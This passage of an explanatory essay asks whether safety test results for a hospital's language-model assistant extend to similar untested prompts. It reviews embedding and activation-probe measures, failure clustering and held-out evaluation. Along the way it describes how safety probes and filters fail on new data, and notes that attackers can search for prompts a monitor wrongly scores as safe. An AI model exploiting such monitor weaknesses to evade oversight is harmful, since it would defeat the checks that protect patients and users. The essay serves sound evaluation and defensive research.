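There is no agreed list of conditions for prompts, so the hospital has to decide for itself what makes its patient's question similar to a tested one. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar is uninformative until someone names the respect. At an airport, two suitcases are alike for the passenger if they are going to the same city, and for the pilot if they weigh the same. The patient's question shares its subject with a tested prompt about drug misuse, its language with a Portuguese question about train times, and its length with a long chat about a novel. Once the hospital names the respect, its claim is no longer vague, but the word "similar" adds nothing to it. The hospital has only a fact, such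 as that both prompts are about drugs, and still needs the linking premise.

The natural reply is to include a respect only if it predicts outcomes. If drug questions fail much more often than travel questions, and Portuguese questions fail no more often than English ones, then the measure for this assistant should include subject but not language. But the respect has to predict results that nobody used to choose it. Suppose 12 of the 3,000 prompts had failed. Those 12 certainly share some property that the other 2,988 lack, even if it is only their positions in the file. That property would match all 12 failures but wouldn't help predict whether the next prompt fails.

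### Four candidates

| Candidate | Differences that change the score | Differences that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard category, such as weapons, fraud or medicine | The kind of harm | Anything within the category, such as a vitamin or a blood thinner |
| Text embedding | Subject, vocabulary, style | Who is asking, what the assistant can do, one small word that reverses the right answer |
| Internal activations | Whatever the model computes from its whole input | Facts the model was never given, consequences outside the conversation |
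| Listed causal features | Who asks, which tools are available, what is at stake | Any circumstance nobody listed, odd wordings that confuse the model |

The causal features come closest to what makes an answer dangerous. The hospital can record that the person asking is a patient, not a pharmacist, that the assistant can or cannot order a repeat prescription, and that a wrong answer could lead to an overdose tonight. The patient's message may not mention any of this, so a measure based only on her words would miss it. A measure can also be unusable if it cannot take in the context. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) could not run two well-known safety filters, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, on attacks against tool-using assistants, because the filters accept only text and cannot represent a description of the available tools.

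A list of features can be incomplete. It also describes only the situation, and the model may handle two equally risky situations quite differently. Embeddings and activations don't require a list, and researchers have tested both against safety labels.

### When closeness in wording misleads

Most embedding measures use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. To compute it, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

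cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

For a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3), the products add up to 3 + 3 = 6 and each length is √10, so the similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. The similarity of a and c = (6, 2) is 20/20 = 1, even though c is twice as long, because cosine similarity ignores length. Lists at right angles score 0, and lists pointing in opposite directions score −1.

The simplest embedding of a sentence has one entry per word, 1 if the sentence contains the word and 0 if it does not. "Can I lean on this?" and "Can I stand on this?" share four of their five words, so their cosine similarity is 4/(√5 · √5) = 0.8. "Is it safe to put my weight on this?" shares only two words with "Can I stand on this?" and scores 2/(√5 · √9), or about 0.3. The question about weight therefore scores much lower than the question about leaning, even though it means nearly the same as "Can I stand on this?" and the question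 about leaning may need the opposite answer. A modern neural embedding would handle the rewording better, but it would not necessarily separate leaning from standing.

The first two questions form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one small detail and in the correct verdict. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 57 such pairs, and later 46 more, to study vision-language models, which take a picture and text together. Each picture and each question is harmless alone, and only one of the two combinations is unsafe. In one pair, the picture shows a railing at a cliff edge, and the questions are whether one can stand "behind" or "beyond" it. The 46 later pairs, which include leaning and standing, cover 15 hazard categories, so sorting by category would not separate the safe member of a pair from the unsafe one either.

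Another 60 pairs keep the question word for word and change a small part of the picture, for instance turning a traffic light red. Any measure that uses only the text of the question gives these pairs a similarity of exactly 1. Three models had to say whether each combination of question and picture was safe. Of their 180 verdicts on the safe pictures, 142 were correct, but the same model also judged the unsafe version correctly in only 66 of those 142 cases (46%). This rate is not an estimate for similar cases in general, because these pairs were designed so that the small change reverses the right answer.

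### Safe examples alone do not show where danger lies

A hospital with a clean test record might average the embeddings of all its safe cases and trust a new case that lies close to the average. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this idea on models' answers rather than on prompts. Kadadekar used three public collections of answers labelled for safety, two by human annotators and one by a jury of language models. Answers about bombs and answers about baking differ in topic as well as in safety, so for the two human-labelled collections Kadadekar kept only prompts that had received both a safe and an unsafe answer. Four models then embedded the answers.

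The result is an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the human-labelled collections, scoring answers by closeness to the safe average gave AUCs between 0.457 and 0.545, which is close to chance. On the jury-labelled collection, it gave 0.358 to 0.405, so unsafe answers tended to lie closer to the safe average than safe answers did.

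An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a patient asks about her dose, and two safe answers, a refusal and a careful explanation, have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it. A careless answer at (1, 0) has a similarity of 1, because it points in the same direction as the average, while the two safe answers are safe in different ways and lie on either side of it.

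In the example, subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives (−0.2, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding, as before, now gives each safe answer −0.16 and the careless one −0.20, so the safe answers rank higher. In Kadadekar's data, the same subtraction raised the AUC to between 0.588 and 0.738 on the human-labelled collections and between 0.754 and 0.793 on the other. The embeddings already contained information about safety, but the safe examples alone could not show in which direction safety increased. Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe answers to other prompts were enough to recover most of the improvement.

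Kadadekar limits the conclusion to a single average compared by cosine similarity, and other methods that learn only from safe examples may do better. Still, the hospital's 3,000 passes mark out a region of the embedding space without showing how safety changes with distance from it. To find out, the hospital needs some failures. If its own assistant has produced none, it will have to use failures from another model, which may fail in different parts of the space.

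### Internal activations and new datasets

Activations seem a better basis for measuring similarity than text because the model's answer depends on them. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) that attacks with different meanings could shift an older open model's activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. However, the activations still grouped the attacks largely by meaning.

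To use activations, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports encouraging results with probes, measured by F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Its probes scored 99% on one benchmark of harmful content and 83% and 84% on two others.

However, recognising a harmful request is different from predicting an unsafe response. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a graphic depiction of violence that Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B refused. A probe for harmful requests scored it 0.998, and a probe for unsafe responses scored it 0.069. Both scores were right, since the request was harmful and the response was safe. A tester who measured similarity with the first probe would have grouped this safe case with the model's failures.

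Probes for harmful requests have also done much worse on prompts from a new source. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from those datasets, but they flagged between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful datasets. A classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, which suggested that the probes relied on surface features. To check, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged most of these harmless requests. Most of the false alarms disappeared when the language model reworded the same innocent content.

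Fomin found a smaller loss with much broader training data, 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. One reason may be that activations also contain information about a prompt's source. A classifier could identify the source dataset from them 89% of the time, and eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so the source alone was enough to label their prompts. Text embeddings also reflect the source, with an average similarity of 0.635 between two texts from the same dataset and 0.545 between texts from different datasets. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none eliminated the drop in AUC.

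Simpler measures may generalise better to new datasets. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, held out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn and averaged the results over nine models. The best single-layer probe fell from an AUC of 0.941 to 0.842. A method that used only the average harmful and average harmless prompt at each layer started lower, at 0.911, but fell only to 0.889. This method resembles Kadadekar's subtraction but uses two reference points, one harmful and one harmless. Another partial remedy is to instruct the model to classify its input, which *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found makes the resulting activations easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels are meaningless.

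The best evidence in favour of activations comes from probes trained on the model's own behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues trained such probes on some requests and tested them on others, using only activations from before the model began to answer. The AUC was 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three other models. Among harmful requests alone it was still 0.973 for Llama, so the probe did more than recognise harmful subjects. This is the most promising of the four candidates because it relates directly to the failure probability f(x). But the held-out requests came from the same type of test as the training requests, and language models supplied the labels. The AUC might not be as high for patients' questions in Portuguese.

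Activations can also be used to compare the safety of whole models. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used them to rank more than 40 models, and the ranking agreed closely with conventional red-teaming while requiring less than 1% as much generated text. Such a ranking can help someone choose a model, but it doesn't show whether that model would answer the patient's question safely.

### Checking the measure

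Before it looks at any outcomes, the hospital should write down its whole method, including the embedding model, the number of neighbours to consult and the rule for turning their results into a prediction. Otherwise it will be tempted to adjust the method until it fits the outcomes. Kadadekar's safe average ranked one set of answers backwards, with an AUC of 0.358. Reversing the score would have raised that to 0.642, but it would also have lowered the AUC on another collection from 0.545 to 0.455. Only someone who had seen the labels could know which collection needed the reversal.

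For this check, the hospital also needs a test set that includes prompts on which the assistant fails at least sometimes, with each prompt run repeatedly. If the assistant passed all 3,000 prompts, every measure would predict the results perfectly, because the prediction would always be "safe".

The hospital can then run a held-out group test, which means hiding a whole group of tested cases, predicting their results from the other groups, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. For example, it could hide every Portuguese prompt and predict each one's failure rate as the average over the ten most similar prompts in other languages, then repeat this for Spanish, Polish and so on. The hidden groups should match the way the hospital wants to extend its verdict. If it is extending the verdict to a new language and to longer conversations, it should hide languages and long conversations.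 Hiding one type of drug would instead test whether the verdict extends to new types of drug.

Many evaluators instead hide a random fifth of the prompts, which makes the measure look better than it is. Suppose, as before, that the 3,000 prompts are 120 templates with 25 rewordings each. Each hidden prompt has 24 other rewordings of the same template, about 19 of which remain visible on average, so its nearest neighbour is almost certainly one of those. Now suppose that 12 of the templates fail in every wording, for reasons unrelated to the measure. Under a random split, the nearest neighbour gives the right answer nearly every time. If the hospital hides a whole template at a time, the nearest neighbour of a failing prompt comes from one of the other 119 templates, of which 11 fail, so the measure catches only about 9% of the failures. The patient's question belongs to no template, so the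 9% figure is the relevant one.

Li, Yang and colleagues made this mistake in the original version of their study. They split the data by row, which let the same request appear on both sides, and later repeated the work with each request confined to one side. Sim and Park likewise keep paired and templated prompts together. Removing duplicates is not always enough, because prompts from one source share a style and format. Fomin got an AUC of 0.997 on the official test sets of six datasets, which contained new prompts from sources already seen in training.

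The measure also has to beat simple alternatives on the same hidden groups, such as prompt length, word counts and the average failure rate of the hazard category, which need very little computation. In one of Li, Yang and colleagues' scenarios, response length alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.995 on Llama, and the probe did better than length on only one of four models. Kadadekar found that twelve surface features, such as length and punctuation, ranked answers better than the safe average did in every comparison. Kadadekar also scored prompts without looking at the answers, and on one full collection this predicted the safety of the answers with an AUC between 0.741 and 0.831. Once every prompt had one safe and one unsafe answer, the same method could do no better than 0.5. Without that control, the measure would have appeared to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones when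 it was only detecting risky prompts. If length and category predict the hidden groups as well as an embedding does, the hospital should use them, because it can explain them to its patients and regulator.

Ranking and calibration need separate checks. A measure ranks well if the cases it scores as riskier fail more often, and it is well calibrated if about 2% of the cases given a 2% risk fail. Predictions of 1%, 2% and 3% for three groups that actually fail 10%, 20% and 30% of the time are in the right order but ten times too low. The vision-language models of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their scores ranked the picture pairs fairly well, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.83, but with a 50% cut-off they classified both pictures correctly in only 15 to 28 of the 60 pairs. The same problem may also explain part of the contrast between the two studies of probes,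 because Wang and colleagues counted how many prompts fell on the right side of a fixed cut-off, while an AUC does not depend on a cut-off.

A similarity measure that ranks cases well is enough for deciding which to test next. A claim that failures are rare, on average or within a region, also needs calibration, and a cut-off set on one collection may not suit another. Even a measure that ranks cases usefully can be a poor filter. Kadadekar set a cut-off meant to let through 5% of unsafe answers. On one human-labelled collection, the corrected score, with the unsafe average subtracted, accepted fewer than 10% of safe answers at that cut-off.

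The hospital should look at the worst hidden group as well as the average. Fomin's probe on Llama classified about 82% of all hidden prompts correctly, but it caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on tool-using assistants and only 42.8% of HarmBench. On another model, the probe caught none of that same set of tool-use attacks. If the hospital relied on the average alone, it would have no warning that its own patients might resemble the worst group. Even a good result for every group would not support the search claim, because the hidden prompts were written without knowledge of the measure, and an attacker can look for prompts that the measure wrongly scores as safe.

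## Whether language model failures cluster

Before paying to check several similarity measures, the hospital wants to know whether any of them is likely to pass. That depends on whether failures cluster, meaning that a case is more likely to fail if its neighbours fail. There is fair evidence that they do, though the effect is moderate and the best study used two small models. But the hospital has only passes on record, and it wants to conclude that a case is safe because its neighbours are. That is a much stronger claim, and it can be false even when failures cluster heavily.

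### Clustered failures and safe neighbourhoods

Suppose we draw pairs of neighbouring prompts at random. Let p be the share of all prompts that fail, a the chance that a prompt fails if its neighbour fails, and b the chance that it fails if its neighbour passes. Every prompt in these pairs has a neighbour that either fails or passes, so

p = p · a + (1 − p) · b,

b = p · (1 − a) / (1 − p).

Suppose the overall failure rate, p, is 1%. If failures do not cluster at all, a prompt's chance of failing is 1% whether its neighbour fails (a) or passes (b). If a is instead 50%, which is very strong clustering, b is 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.5%. A failing neighbour then multiplies the risk by fifty, while a passing neighbour only halves it, because most prompts pass anyway. For a passing neighbour to bring the risk down to one in a million, a would have to be 99.99%, so that practically every neighbour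 of a failing prompt also failed.

Twenty similar behaviours passing their tests is stronger evidence that an untested behaviour is safe than one passing. How much stronger depends on the size of the failure regions, which we can't tell from passing results alone.

### Failure regions in ordinary software

Software testers noticed that failures cluster long before there were language models. According to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), several research groups independently found that the inputs that make a program fail tend to form contiguous regions, more often blocks or strips than isolated points. The survey adds that passing inputs must then lie together too, so an input close to one that passed will probably also pass. This is true but not very informative, because a program that fails on one input in a thousand will probably pass on a randomly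 chosen input as well.

*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives an example that shows how close a failure can be to a pass. A program takes two numbers between 0 and 10 and should check whether x + y > 4, but the programmer typed 3 instead of 4. The program therefore fails whenever the sum is above 3 and at most 4. These inputs form a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the possible inputs. The input (1.9, 1.9) fails because its sum is 3.8, while (2.1, 2.1) passes with a sum of 4.2. Although the failures form one unbroken strip, every passing input along its edges has failing neighbours.

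Chen and his co-authors used the clustering of failures to find them sooner. At each step, their method generates ten random inputs and runs the one farthest from those that have already passed. On twelve small numerical programs with planted errors, it needed between 1% and 52% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure, and at least 34% fewer on nine of them. In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) tried the method on 3,727 programs with artificial faults and found it only slightly more likely than random testing to hit a failure with a fixed number of tests. Calculating the distances also took so long that random testing was usually a better use of the time. The time spent on distances matters less for language models, since producing an answer usually takes far more computation than comparing two embeddings.

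In adaptive random testing, a pass is a reason to test somewhere else next, whereas the hospital would take it as a reason to stop testing.

### Hidden failures in two small models

The most direct evidence on language models comes from a September 2026 study by Broadwater and Broadwater. They found that many prompts with five clean runs fail when sampled further, and asked whether anyone could have predicted which ones. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public set of risky requests, five times each on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They then ran every prompt another 150 times in a separate batch, for a total of 854,100 answers per model in that batch.

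Qwen answered unsafely about 7.5% of the time in both batches, so five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average but not to find all the prompts responsible. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the first batch, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the second. Gemma answered unsafely only 0.63% of the time, and 214 (3.8%) of the 5,610 prompts with no failure in its first batch later failed.

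Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier built from many small decision trees to rank the clean prompts by risk. Its inputs were an embedding of each prompt and 35 simple text features, such as word counts and negations. They trained it only on the five-run results and tested it on held-out groups, each containing all the prompts with the same intent.

Of the 493 Qwen prompts that the classifier ranked in the riskiest tenth, 201 (40.8%) later failed. A random tenth would have contained about 79 failures. For Gemma, 40 of 561 (7.1%) failed, compared with about 21 expected in a random tenth. The riskiest tenth therefore contained 2.54 times as many failures as a random tenth for Qwen (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81) and 1.87 times as many for Gemma (1.34 to 2.36).

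The study also included much simpler rankings, two of which use only a prompt's neighbours. In this table, a "failing prompt" is one that failed in the first five runs.

| How the clean prompts were ranked | Qwen: later failures in the top 493 | Gemma: later failures in the top 561 |
|---|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Longest prompt first | 65 | 35 |
| Average similarity to the five most similar failing prompts | 190 | 36 |
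| Share of failing prompts among the 20 nearest | 183 | 39 |
| Classifier, text features only | 196 | 24 |
| Classifier, embedding only | 193 | 37 |
| Classifier, embedding and text features | 201 | 40 |

For Qwen, the two neighbour rankings are good evidence of clustering. Ranking prompts by the number of failures among their 20 nearest neighbours, all of which had a different intent, found more than twice as many failures as chance and nearly as many as the best classifier. The evidence for Gemma is weaker. Ranking prompts from longest to shortest found 35 failures, and the neighbour rankings found 36 and 39, so closeness in the embedding may have added little to what length alone could predict. Even for Qwen, 35 crude text features did as well as the embedding, which suggests that the failing prompts may have been as similar in style as in meaning. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test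 the differences between methods statistically, and a gap of three or four prompts is weak evidence that one method is better.

They repeated the exercise for Qwen on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, with 25 runs of each, but there were too few failures to learn from. With a safety instruction and under the study's main definition of failure, only two clean prompts later failed, one of which was in the top tenth of the ranking. None of the four comparisons on this set showed that the ranking was better than chance.

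The results are also less certain because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, makes mistakes. It agreed with a human reader on 80% of 200 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.598 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The human saw nothing wrong with 19% of the answers that the judge had called failures, and such false alarms accumulate over many runs. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers to a prompt, a perfectly safe prompt has a 1 − 0.99^150 = 78% chance of being counted as a "hidden failure". Some of the 790 are probably false alarms. The same judge also labelled the five-run results, so the classifier may partly have learned which prompts produce false alarms.

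### The failures that the ranking missed

The ranking is useful to a tester with a limited budget. Running the top tenth of Qwen's clean prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 answers and finds 201 failing prompts instead of 79.

The ranking gives much less reassurance about prompts outside the riskiest tenth. Those prompts accounted for 589 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures. Knowing that a prompt was in this group lowered its chance of a hidden failure only from 16.0% to 13.3% for Qwen, and from 3.8% to 3.4% for Gemma. The formula for a and b is lopsided in the same way. The ranking could identify a group with a far higher failure rate, but the remaining prompts were almost as risky as the full set.

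Some of this is due to the cut-off. There were 790 failures and only 493 places in the top tenth, so even a perfect ranking would have left 297 failures among the remaining prompts, a rate of 6.7%. The prompts at the bottom of the list may also fail much less often than the 13.3% average. But the scores are only meant to rank prompts, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that "a low score does not establish safety".

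The 13.3% is the share of prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs. A prompt that fails once in 150 runs is much less dangerous to any one user than that figure suggests. But by the 3/n bound, a prompt with 150 clean runs might still have a failure probability of up to 2%, so some of the prompts counted as clean would also fail if they were run more times.

The hospital would need to generalise further than the study tested. The study used the same system throughout, and every held-out intent came from the same benchmark as the training prompts and was written in much the same style. Patients' questions late in a conversation about treatment differ more from any benchmark than the parts of AIRBench differ from each other.

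### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

Wrong answers are much more common than dangerous ones, so researchers have more data on whether the wrong ones cluster. Some of it comes from work on routers, programs that choose which of several language models should answer a query by predicting which will get it right. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that queries close together in an embedding tend to suit the same models, consistently enough for a simple nearest-neighbour rule to compete with elaborate routers. It recommends measuring, before relying on such a rule, whether the distance between two queries correlates with how much the models' results on them agree.

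*The Routing Plateau* (2026) confirms that nearest neighbours is hard to beat. On five benchmarks, trained routers improved on it by at most 0.006 in ranking the models that answered correctly above those that did not. However, all the methods had trouble predicting whether a particular model would get a particular query right, so the hospital should not have much confidence in nearest neighbours just because no method did much better.

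Failures can also cluster by school subject or topic. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by which of 49 curriculum skills each problem tests. They looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors, so someone who avoided that skill would still have met nearly nine tenths of them. The difference between the models does not show that GPT-4o's errors were less clustered, because a more accurate model will naturally have fewer skills above a fixed error rate.

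Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the bad groups without the curriculum labels. A language model scored each method's descriptions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known groups. Giving GPT-4o the list of wrong answers and asking for a pattern often produced a score near 4. One method that clustered embeddings never scored above 3.25, and another scored between 1.67 and 4.53. The low scores could reflect poor clusters or poor descriptions of good clusters, but in either case a hospital could not rely on clustering embeddings to find groups that a curriculum already lists.

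Somebody has to apply even a good description to new cases. In a study with 20 participants, Stringham and colleagues taught people a model's error patterns and asked them, before and after, which questions they should use it for. Eighteen people improved, but accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. This was probably because people matched those questions to descriptions that did not apply. The hospital's staff could make the same mistake with a rule such as "the assistant is reliable on simple medication questions", because they have to decide which questions are simple.

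### When the error is part of the measure

Some of the clearest clusters in the literature come from similarity measures that include the outcome, meaning whether models failed. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compared ways of grouping 1,253 benchmark tasks that at least one leading model had failed. Grouping them by meaning alone, with a text embedding, left 45.2% of the tasks ungrouped. The groups that did form had a silhouette score of 0.09, where 0 means that groups barely stand apart and 1 means that they are completely separate. Grouping the tasks by which of 18 models had failed them left 20.3% ungrouped and raised the score to 0.21.

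This is mainly a negative result for similarity of meaning. The better score for failure patterns is less informative, because groups built from failure patterns will share them. Saban tried to rule out chance by shuffling each model's results 1,000 times, and no shuffled version matched the original score. But Saban kept the groups fitted to the original results, so the shuffled results were bound to score worse. A fairer test would form new groups after each shuffle, which Saban judged would take too much computation.

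Saban's other check is more convincing. Saban left one model out, built the groups from the rest, and predicted which groups the missing model would do badly on. The AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. So the groups contain information, but to use it for its patient's question, the hospital would first have to run that question on several other models and mark the answers.

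One cluster in the multi-turn part of the study looks relevant to long conversations. It contains 162 conversation tasks, mostly of the greatest depth tested, and all five models failed them. The silhouette score for the multi-turn part was 0.92, but a high score is almost automatic because five pass-or-fail results allow only 2^5 = 32 patterns, and tasks that every model fails have identical ones. The interesting finding is that failures are concentrated in long conversations, which a simple count by length would have shown.

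*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes new test questions, finds ones that a model gets wrong, and has GPT-5.2 describe each mistake. The system then embeds each question together with the description of the mistake and looks for dense groups. Huang, Jiang and colleagues include the description because embeddings of the questions alone tend to group them by topic and mix different kinds of mistake. This is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to know what to repair.

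Grouping questions by embeddings that include a description of the model's error cannot show that similar questions fail together. Suppose a model gets one question about a night flight wrong and another about when to take a tablet, both because it miscounts the hours past midnight. Adding "miscounts the hours past midnight" to each question moves their embeddings closer together, even if the questions themselves have little in common. A hospital that wants to predict whether the model will get a patient's untested question wrong has no error description to add. It therefore cannot tell which group the question belongs to until it knows whether the model gets it wrong, which is what it was trying to predict.

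The system also clusters only failures. Forty failures about the timing of tablets might form a tight group, but the risk in that group depends on how many questions of the same kind the model answered correctly. If it answered 20 correctly, it failed two thirds of them. If it answered 40,000 correctly, it failed about one in a thousand. The search method adds another bias. Part of it makes small changes to existing questions, and it returns more often to questions whose variants have already failed, so some groups are dense partly because the search generated more questions there. Even with these biases toward clustering, between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures belonged to no group in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure.

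A similar problem affects studies that embed a model's answers. For *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) collected 1,024 answers from Llama 2 13B, an older open model, to three dangerous prompts. When they plotted embeddings of the answers, the unsafe ones mostly formed compact groups away from the safe ones, with some overlap that they attribute to the embedding. They use this separation to search for a model's unsafe answers more efficiently. But the separation is unsurprising, because a refusal and a page of instructions are very different texts. Each prompt also produced both safe and unsafe answers, so a tester could not use the plots to identify other dangerous prompts. In Kadadekar's tests, closeness to the average safe answer ranked answers little better than chance, which suggests that even answers separate less cleanly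 once the data covers many prompts.

Plots of this kind prove little in any case. The model represents each answer with thousands of numbers, and a method called UMAP reduces them to two so the answers can be plotted. UMAP tries to keep close neighbours together, but it has to distort most of the other distances. The sizes of the groups and the gaps between them depend on its settings, and some settings produce clumps even from random noise. A count in the original embedding is more reliable. For each failing case, the hospital could find the ten nearest cases and see what share of them failed, then do the same for each passing case. Those two shares correspond to a and b.

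### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests distance-based predictions on cases that really are new. It studies models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. It tests alarms meant to sound before the robot fails. Some of these alarms compare the model's current internal activations with those from earlier attempts, and sound when the current activations are closer to past failures than to past successes.

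Podolinsky and colleagues scored each alarm by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm that sounded equally often on successes and failures would score at most 20%. On new attempts at familiar tasks in one simulator, an alarm based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the activations usually vary, scored 71.2%. When the researchers held out a whole skill, such as stacking objects, it scored 15.9%. The score of an alarm based on ordinary straight-line distance fell from 68.5% to 19.0%, so neither alarm was useful on a new skill.

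Podolinsky and colleagues' own alarm, a small neural network trained on activations from before each failure, fell from 67.8% to 39.0% in the same test, so it was still useful but much weaker. They also set its threshold to meet stated limits on false alarms and missed failures. In the simulator runs where the method could certify such a threshold, both limits always held on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the target. The guarantee depends on new attempts coming from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, and attempts at a new task do not.

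A robot dropping a bowl is very different from an assistant giving dangerous advice, so the hospital should not apply the robot study's percentages to its assistant. But the hospital's patients would be unlike the cases the assistant was tested on, just as stacking was new to the alarm, and in the robot study good results on familiar tasks did not predict the collapse on stacking.

### Evidence from frontier models

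No published study appears to have tested whether safety failures cluster in a current frontier model by running many prompts repeatedly and comparing the neighbours of failures with those of passes. One obstacle is that such models fail less often. Gemma, with 0.63% unsafe answers, produced 214 hidden failures in 854,100 runs. A model that fails a hundred times less often might produce only a few in the same number of runs, which would be too few to support much of a conclusion, as with StrongREJECT.

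The closest direct test uses easy tasks, and it rules out only the most extreme kind of clustering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 families of four prompts, with six runs of each prompt. One task is to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts in a family differ in names, order or layout but require the same skill at the same difficulty, so they are about as similar as separate test cases can be.

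The top five models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time, but their chance of getting all four prompts in a family right in all four runs averaged 85.8%. If their errors had all fallen in a few families that they always got wrong, they would have had a perfect record on at least 96% of families. The overall scores are consistent both with errors scattered over many families, one prompt at a time, and with clustering, where errors gather in a smaller number of families whose prompts all fail occasionally.

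A weak link between failures within a family can look strong when expressed as a ratio. In an invented example, 100 families have four prompts each. Ten families have one failing prompt, four have two, and the rest have none, so 18 of the 400 prompts fail, or 4.5%. If one prompt fails, the chance that another given prompt in the same family fails is about 15%, more than three times the average. If the first prompt passes, the chance is 4.0%. A tester looking for failures should therefore try the relatives of a failing prompt, but a pass barely changes the chance that a related prompt will fail.

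Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so their prompts were not a random sample, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Failures to refuse a dangerous request might form larger regions than failures to count mugs, perhaps because safety training makes a model cautious about a whole subject, or they might form smaller ones. To find out for its own assistant, the hospital would have to collect enough failures to measure both a and b.

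## Checking whether a verdict holds for close variants of a tested prompt

Suppose that in one of the hospital's tested prompts, which is close to the patient's question, someone asks in English whether to take two tablets after missing one, and the assistant answers safely. Before relying on that result for a different person in a different language, the hospital can check with fairly little effort whether it still holds when the prompt changes slightly. How useful these checks are depends on how fast the failure probability can change between neighbouring prompts.

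### The smoothness bound

Let d be the distance between two prompts on the hospital's chosen measure, for instance 1 minus their cosine similarity. The smoothness assumption is that the failure probability changes by at most L per unit of distance. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If the hospital has tested prompt x, then for any neighbour y at distance d,

f(y) ≤ f(x) + L · d.

With a tested failure probability of 0.001, L = 0.5 and d = 0.02, the neighbour's failure probability is at most 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.011, eleven times the tested figure. Testing x more thoroughly would hardly lower this bound, because the assumption alone contributes 0.010.

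Establishing the 0.001 alone takes about 3,000 clean runs of that single prompt, by the 3/n bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents another method for a single fixed prompt, which searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the judge makes no mistakes, f(x) is guaranteed to be at least this total. But the smoothness bound requires an upper limit on f(x), which still has to come from repeated runs.

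L is harder to find than f(x). It can be estimated by taking many pairs of prompts, dividing each pair's difference in failure probability by the distance between the prompts, and keeping the largest result. This gives only a lower bound on L, because an untested pair may have a steeper slope. Suppose the steepest pair in the sample has a slope of 0.5, and an untested pair at distance 0.02 has failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.901. The untested pair's slope is 0.9/0.02 = 45. Using 0.5 for L would put the upper bound on the second prompt's failure probability at 0.011, when the actual probability is 0.901. Chance can also make the estimate too high. If one prompt fails once in 50 runs and another at the same distance never fails in 50, the estimated slope is 1, even if the two prompts are equally safe.

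Text makes this worse because it changes in discrete steps, with no sentence halfway between "with food" and "without food". Some L exists for any finite list of prompts, as long as no two of them are at distance zero, so the assumption is rarely false outright. But the true L may be so large that the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out.

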